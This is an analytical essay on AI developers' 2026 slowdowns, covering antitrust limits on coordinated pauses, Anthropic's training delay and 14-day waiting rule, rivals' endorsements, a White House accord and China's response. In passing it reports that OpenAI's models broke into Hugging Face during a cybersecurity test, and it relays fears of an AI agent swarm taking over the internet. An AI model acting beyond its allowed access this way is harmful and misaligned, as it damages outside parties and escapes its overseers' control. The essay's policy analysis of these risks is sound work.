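In this scheme, bad news about one developer makes the others more careful, whereas an escape clause makes them less careful. Mistakes therefore cause delays instead of reducing safety. If three developers each take a test every three months, and a safe model fails 2 percent of the time, all three will pause unnecessarily about once every four years. Rivals also learn what a competitor's model can do. Based on Ding's model, that knowledge could tempt them to speed up if they were not bound to stop.

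American antitrust law treats a pause that competitors agree on differently from one that a company chooses alone, even though customers might lose the same products in both cases. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A developer that pauses on its own has made no agreement, even if it hopes that others will follow. Two competitors that promise each other to stop releasing models for six months have agreed to limit output, which courts ordinarily condemn without asking whether the companies had a good reason.

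The legal risk is small if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, and large if the developers sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

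A published matching promise may be harder to classify as either independent action or an agreement. Anthropic wrote its policy alone, and would still be acting alone if it only watched its competitors and adjusted. But if several companies answered each other's promises with their own, a court might begin to see an agreement.

Courts might not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any deal. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Clearer guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have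 opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, could reduce the uncertainty. A law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the problem, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its rivals. In June 2026, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

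## Anthropic's 2026 slowdown and the responses of rivals, Washington and Beijing

In June 2026, with no such law in prospect, Anthropic called for an option to pause AI development. By the end of November it was practicing a little restraint itself, and its competitors and two governments had responded. They were responding mostly to proposals, so their reactions are weaker evidence about the effects of restraint than the attention might suggest.

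| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic called for an option to pause |
| July | Employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for tools to pace AI development |
| August 18 | OpenAI announced its partial pause |
| Around September 1 | Anthropic disclosed that it had halted some training for several weeks |
| September 12 | Amodei published a plan for slowing down and promised to admit embedded evaluators |
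| September 29 | Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House |
| November 30 | Amodei proposed principles for a federal law and announced a training delay |

### What Anthropic asked for and what it did

Anthropic did not slow its own releases in June. In the week of Amodei's essay on AI policy, it released Claude Fable 5, the first model of the Mythos class available to the public. Anthropic also filed a draft for its share sale early that month, according to The Decoder.

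The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools, but it too did not ask any company to slow down. Its 1,386 signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another signer, John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, hoped laboratories would begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

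OpenAI then paused part of its training because its models had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. When Amodei set out his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave that incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents that behaved no better could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of models, which he thought had sped up progress drastically since about the summer.

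Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, but not to halt training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control.

Under his plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators.

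In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei wanted them to check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. By November 30, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. A company gives up some secrecy by letting them in, but this does not slow it down. Their access matters for restraint because it could let outsiders check later promises to slow down.

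In November, Anthropic did more by itself, although still less than Amodei wanted the law to require of everyone.

| Subject | What Amodei proposed for the industry | What Anthropic did alone |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A legal requirement | Promised them in September and had begun by November |
| Using a new frontier model to improve future ones | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |
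| Pace of training | Coordinated limits | Delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |
| Release of new models | Risk assessments, testing and audits | Paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved |

Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November to January and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, were now following.

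### How much a waiting period slows research

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would postpone that moment by 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the proposed legal minimum, would postpone it by 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half.

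Häggström's 84 days is generous to Anthropic, as he points out himself, because it assumes that no progress happens during the wait. Researchers would in fact continue with the previous model. If a new model makes research $s$ times as fast as the old one did, a wait of $W$ days sets the developer back by only

$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days. Suppose a new model makes research 25 percent faster. In 14 days with the old model, the developer does what would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so it loses 2.8 days.

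| Effect of the new model on research | Days lost with a 14-day wait | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent faster | 2.8 | 12 | 18 |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| No progress without the new model | 14 | 60 | 90 |

A waiting period like this slows a developer most when a new model is a big improvement, which is also when the developer most needs time to study it. But a developer loses little by waiting 14 days, even then. Anthropic's wording also leaves a gap, because the wait starts after training and would not by itself prevent the company from using a partly trained version of the model for research.

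Amodei called the wait a "first small step," and Anthropic may lengthen it. Even a short trial could show other developers that the rule is workable, much as Anthropic's filters for biological weapons showed in 2025 that such filters were workable. It might also show how hard it is to keep a new model away from hundreds of researchers who want to use it.

Häggström mainly objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He believes a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. This puts him opposite the writer Scott Alexander in a recent debate over whether AI companies should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which Alexander has argued against. Amodei rejects stopping as "infeasible and undesirable," partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

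### What the training delay cost, and who could check it

The six-week delay was a larger sacrifice. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival that kept going, the delay would halve its lead.

The actual loss might be smaller. Anthropic could use the computers reserved for the run to serve customers or test ideas, and its researchers could use the time to improve the model's design. A run that starts in January may therefore produce a better model than one that started in November. But a delay in one generation can also delay the next, which would make the loss larger. Outsiders do not know enough about Anthropic's plans to say which effect is greater.

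The announcement also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By then the company had sold the shares and raised its money, so bad news about its next model could no longer lower the price it received. It could still hurt employees and early investors who kept their shares, though the share price actually rose.

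Moving the capabilities staff may be the most convincing change, because it resembles what Jervis called an index. A company that only wanted to look careful would be reluctant to take senior people away from building its next product. But Anthropic could move them back, and some of the security work would protect its own trade secrets. Amodei also said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Any company would want to do that, so the fixes show effort but are weak evidence of restraint.

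Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. If so, rivals have no reason to conclude that Anthropic had found a new danger. But they have more reason to think it was willing to give something up, because a developer that stops after an accident may have had no choice.

Rivals could confirm little of this from outside. They would notice if Anthropic released no major new model for a while, but they could not see whether it had really planned to start training in November. An embedded evaluator could compare the new date with earlier schedules and orders for computing, and check the 14-day wait against records of who had used the new model and for what. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so rivals would have more reason to trust confirmation by someone else than another assurance from Amodei.

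### Nine hours of agreement

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's competitors responded to the September essay within hours. Amodei published it at 10 a.m. on Saturday, September 12. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct."

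None of the three named a training run or model that his company would delay. A chief executive can endorse the essay without giving anything up, so an endorsement should not change anyone's expectations by much. Suppose an observer thought a given company had a 30 percent chance of slowing down. If a chief executive who meant to slow down would endorse the essay 90 percent of the time, and one who did not would endorse it 70 percent of the time, the endorsement should raise the observer's estimate only to about 36 percent.

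Musk's endorsement was the most surprising, because he had deliberately stayed out of earlier calls for the industry to slow down. It shows that he had changed his public position, but not whether he had also changed his company's plans.

Altman's most concrete statement that weekend was that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This could be a real sacrifice, but he said it in an interview on Friday, the day before the essay appeared, so he was not reacting to its publication.

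OpenAI also matched Anthropic's one firm pledge. Huamani reported on September 16 that both companies had committed to embedded evaluators. If OpenAI committed after Amodei's essay, this is the best evidence that Anthropic's example influenced a rival, because two companies would not usually decide independently to give evaluators continuing, employee-like access. But METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, works with several developers and could have discussed the idea with both companies.

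| Company | Words on September 12 | Pledge by September 16 | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman agreed with pacing | Embedded evaluators | Had paused some training in August, and offered GPT-6.2 Astra by December |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis called the direction correct | None that Huamani reported | Was crediting self-improvement for Gemini's progress in November |
| SpaceXAI | Musk said Amodei was right | None that Huamani reported | Announced no delay with the endorsement |

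The companies' conduct changed less than their language. OpenAI's pause came before Amodei's plan and was narrow enough that, ten days after announcing the pause, the company was training the new internal model that later solved Navier–Stokes. By December OpenAI was offering an updated version of Astra, the model whose release it had slowed in August. Anthropic also kept going for a while and had released a newer Mythos model by early November.

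Google DeepMind's behavior is the hardest to reconcile with its leader's endorsement. Constantin reported that on November 29, the day before Amodei asked for a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI, the company credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model. Hassabis had not broken a promise, because he had endorsed only the general direction of a plan whose second part required everyone to move together. In the terms of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follower may race to catch up and still slow down once it draws level, but Google's actions that autumn could not show whether it would do so.

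That same Saturday night, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know that their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture" (shaping rules to suit themselves) or an election-season trick.

Anthropic met part of this challenge eleven weeks later. It delayed training voluntarily, and did so after the November elections, when a delay could no longer help anyone win votes. Sacks had not specified how long a slowdown would have to last, so he could still dismiss the six-week delay as too short. By his test, though, it should count as some evidence that Anthropic meant what it said.

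Amodei believes that rivals copy Anthropic mostly for less public reasons. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Restraint could plausibly spread this way, because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers and executives notice when they lose a recruit.

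It may also mislead the companies that hear it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give competitors an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about it. He thinks the results are usually good anyway.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that a company that leads in order to set an example also drives its competitors to build more powerful AI. Amodei agrees that Anthropic speeds up the field when it is ahead. He thinks being ahead also gives the company more influence, though its example would still have some effect from behind. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low, so he doesn't think spreading them through competition justifies a faster race. The training delay avoids part of the problem, because Anthropic can set that example only by giving up some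 of its lead.

### Washington keeps restraint voluntary

The day after Amodei's September essay, President Donald Trump played down the calls for government action. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins." Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they created but also stressed staying ahead of China.

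Other politicians wanted to act before Amodei wrote anything. Berkowitz reports that legislators were begging Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was already trying to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. AI executives who endorsed pacing that weekend may have been trying to prevent something stricter, and their companies would have shared that reason to sound cautious even without Anthropic's example.

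Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, it also includes external reviews but no legally binding rules.

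Amodei later said that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Both descriptions can be right, because the government accepted part of Amodei's case for checking what AI companies do but not his case for slowing them down. Outside reviews would have been easier to agree on than a slowdown, because they do not require anyone to give up a lead.

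During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the administration also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it as a step toward international coordination. His plan probably was not the main reason for the agreement, since reporters had expected Trump and Xi to discuss AI governance, and the Hugging Face incident would explain a hotline for accidents at least as well.

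Amodei's November proposals went further than the accord. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to obey the waiting period and any other legal limits on pace. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published a day after the proposals, Terry (2026) wrote that they had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic." That may change, since Lotz expected the balance of power in Washington to shift and saw demands for new restrictions growing.

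Critics in Washington mainly objected that a slowdown would help China. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed more than that. He and his critics therefore disagree mostly about how long the lead is and whether the government can extend it.

The objection is stronger against a slowdown by all American companies than against Anthropic's delay. If OpenAI and Google keep going while Anthropic waits six weeks, China gains little on the United States, and the benefit goes mainly to Anthropic's American competitors. The pause in general releases might even slow some Chinese developers, who cannot easily train their own models on the outputs of a model they cannot use. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused these developers of using this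 technique, called distillation, to extract capabilities from American models.

### Why Beijing read the plan as containment

In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep American AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, block smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in other countries. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, but wrote that global pacing would require China's cooperation.

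These demands were part of the reasoning behind the slowdown. If American developers can slow down only by the length of their lead, anything that holds China back gives them more time. For example, if they are nine months ahead and chip controls slow Chinese developers by another six, the Americans could spend fifteen months on safety work without falling behind. Amodei sees the added time as a chance to make AI safe for everyone, but a Chinese official could see it as a delay imposed on China so that American companies can be careful and still stay in first place.

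In Beijing's brief official reply on September 14, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* had been blunter a day earlier, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China.

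News reports differed on which Chinese ministry had answered the essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributed the response to the Commerce Ministry and quoted it as calling the essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. But in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026), Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify "your response yesterday" to the calls for a slowdown, so the Foreign Ministry had replied on September 14. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) agrees, and describes the Commerce Ministry as rejecting the separate accusation about distillation. Stan may have merged the two disputes, or the Commerce Ministry may have commented on both.

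The clarification was milder than the original reply. Guo said that with AI developing at incredible speed, it was all the more important to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control." He did not mention containment or chips in that part of his answer. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. So Beijing objected to an American company's plan for who should slow down and who should decide, but did not deny the danger.

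China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on the day of Guo's first reply, two days after Amodei's essay. The framework was almost certainly not a response to the essay, because officials could hardly have revised its classification of risks and written new recommendations in two days.

In *Global Times* interviews quoted by Stan, three Chinese researchers gave fuller versions of the complaint. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued instead that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure."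 A foreign government will then treat its chief executive's essay as something close to official policy.

State media chose these experts, so their views can't be taken as a sample of Chinese opinion. But The Decoder had made a similar criticism outside China, describing Amodei's June essay, which favored an alliance of democracies protected by export controls, as "Cold War logic in AI clothing." Reactive devaluation may have made Chinese readers more hostile to an American proposal, but the call for chip controls was reason enough for them to see the plan as containment.

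Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Amodei has no easy answer. If Washington dropped the controls, American developers would have less time to slow down, because Chinese ones would catch up sooner. If it kept them, China would have less reason to join a slowdown meant to become global. An agreement would have to give China something it valued more than the chance to catch up, such as verified limits on American training runs.

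A Chinese developer could also doubt that American companies would slow down at all. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), telecommunications expert Ma Jihua said that slowing everyone else appeals to companies that are struggling to keep their lead. "No company will actually slow down," he predicted. Anthropic's six-week November delay contradicts that prediction as he worded it. But Ma also expected American companies to use the talk of a slowdown to hold back China, and one company's delay does not prove him wrong about that.

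Qi also cited figures suggesting that the American lead was already short. The Stanford AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and JPMorgan judged that some of the summer's free Chinese models came close to the best American ones. A gap in test scores does not translate directly into months, and American companies may have stronger models that they have not released. Still, if the lead is that short, American developers have little time to slow down under Amodei's own rule, even if they want to.

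### Whose interest the plan would serve

Sacks and the *Global Times* rarely agree, but both suspected Amodei of self-interest. Li Yong, a trade researcher quoted by Qi, thought AI companies were using the risks as an excuse because their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Sacks expected the companies to seek rules that suited them.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposed federal bill, which gave the company's critics something to cite. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company that fears government interference would want a high threshold, and many harmful products would fall below this one.

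But the bar is low compared with the disasters developers say they worry about. The internet takeover in Amodei's scenario would cause damage hundreds of times larger. The bar is also far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the government could intervene against some smaller dangers too. How often it could intervene would depend on who had to prove the danger and how certain they had to be.

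Other parts of Amodei's position are hard to explain as self-interest. In November he opposed a federal law that would prevent states from passing stricter ones. He also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the new rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for a single national standard and protection from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points.

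Amodei could be sincere and still benefit. Limits that bind all companies equally preserve their ranking, and Anthropic was at or near the front. The same limits would also let it do safety work that it otherwise could not do. Both a careful leader and a selfish one would want rules that bind everyone, so outsiders cannot infer Anthropic's motives from its proposals for such rules. They can learn more from what it does when nobody else is bound. The six-week delay is therefore evidence in its favor, though the 14-day wait is hardly any evidence.

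### The incident or the example

The Hugging Face incident probably explains more of the autumn's responses than Anthropic's example does. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people became far more alarmed in August as details came out. OpenAI's partial pause came more than three weeks before Amodei published his plan, and OpenAI published a long statement supporting mandatory national safety requirements a few days before the September essay.

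Amodei was also responding to the incident, and he urged all frontier companies to act as if it had happened to them. The incident was therefore a common shock, so at least part of the agreement on September 12 reflects what all the executives had learned over the summer.

A comparison with earlier appeals supports the same conclusion. Anthropic called for an option to pause in June, and the employees published their statement in July, before most people knew what had happened at OpenAI. Musk did not join either call, but in September, after the incident, he endorsed a similar message within an hour. But by then progress had also accelerated, the elections were close, and Amodei offered a more detailed plan than anyone had before.

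Anthropic's example still seems to have affected the timing and content of some responses. Four rival companies are unlikely to have declared their support for pacing within nine hours of each other by chance, and Musk and Altman both named Amodei when they did. His essay gave executives who were already worried an occasion to say so together, so that none of them had to speak alone. It may also have made embedded evaluators the standard way to show good faith, at least for OpenAI. These were effects of a proposal and a pledge, as Anthropic had not yet delayed its next pretraining run.

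The November delay is a better test of Anthropic's influence on its rivals, because Amodei said that no incident caused it. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind postpones a scheduled training run without having had an accident of its own, or adopts a waiting period with the same unusual terms, Anthropic's example will be a likely reason. As of December 5, its competitors had had less than a week to respond.
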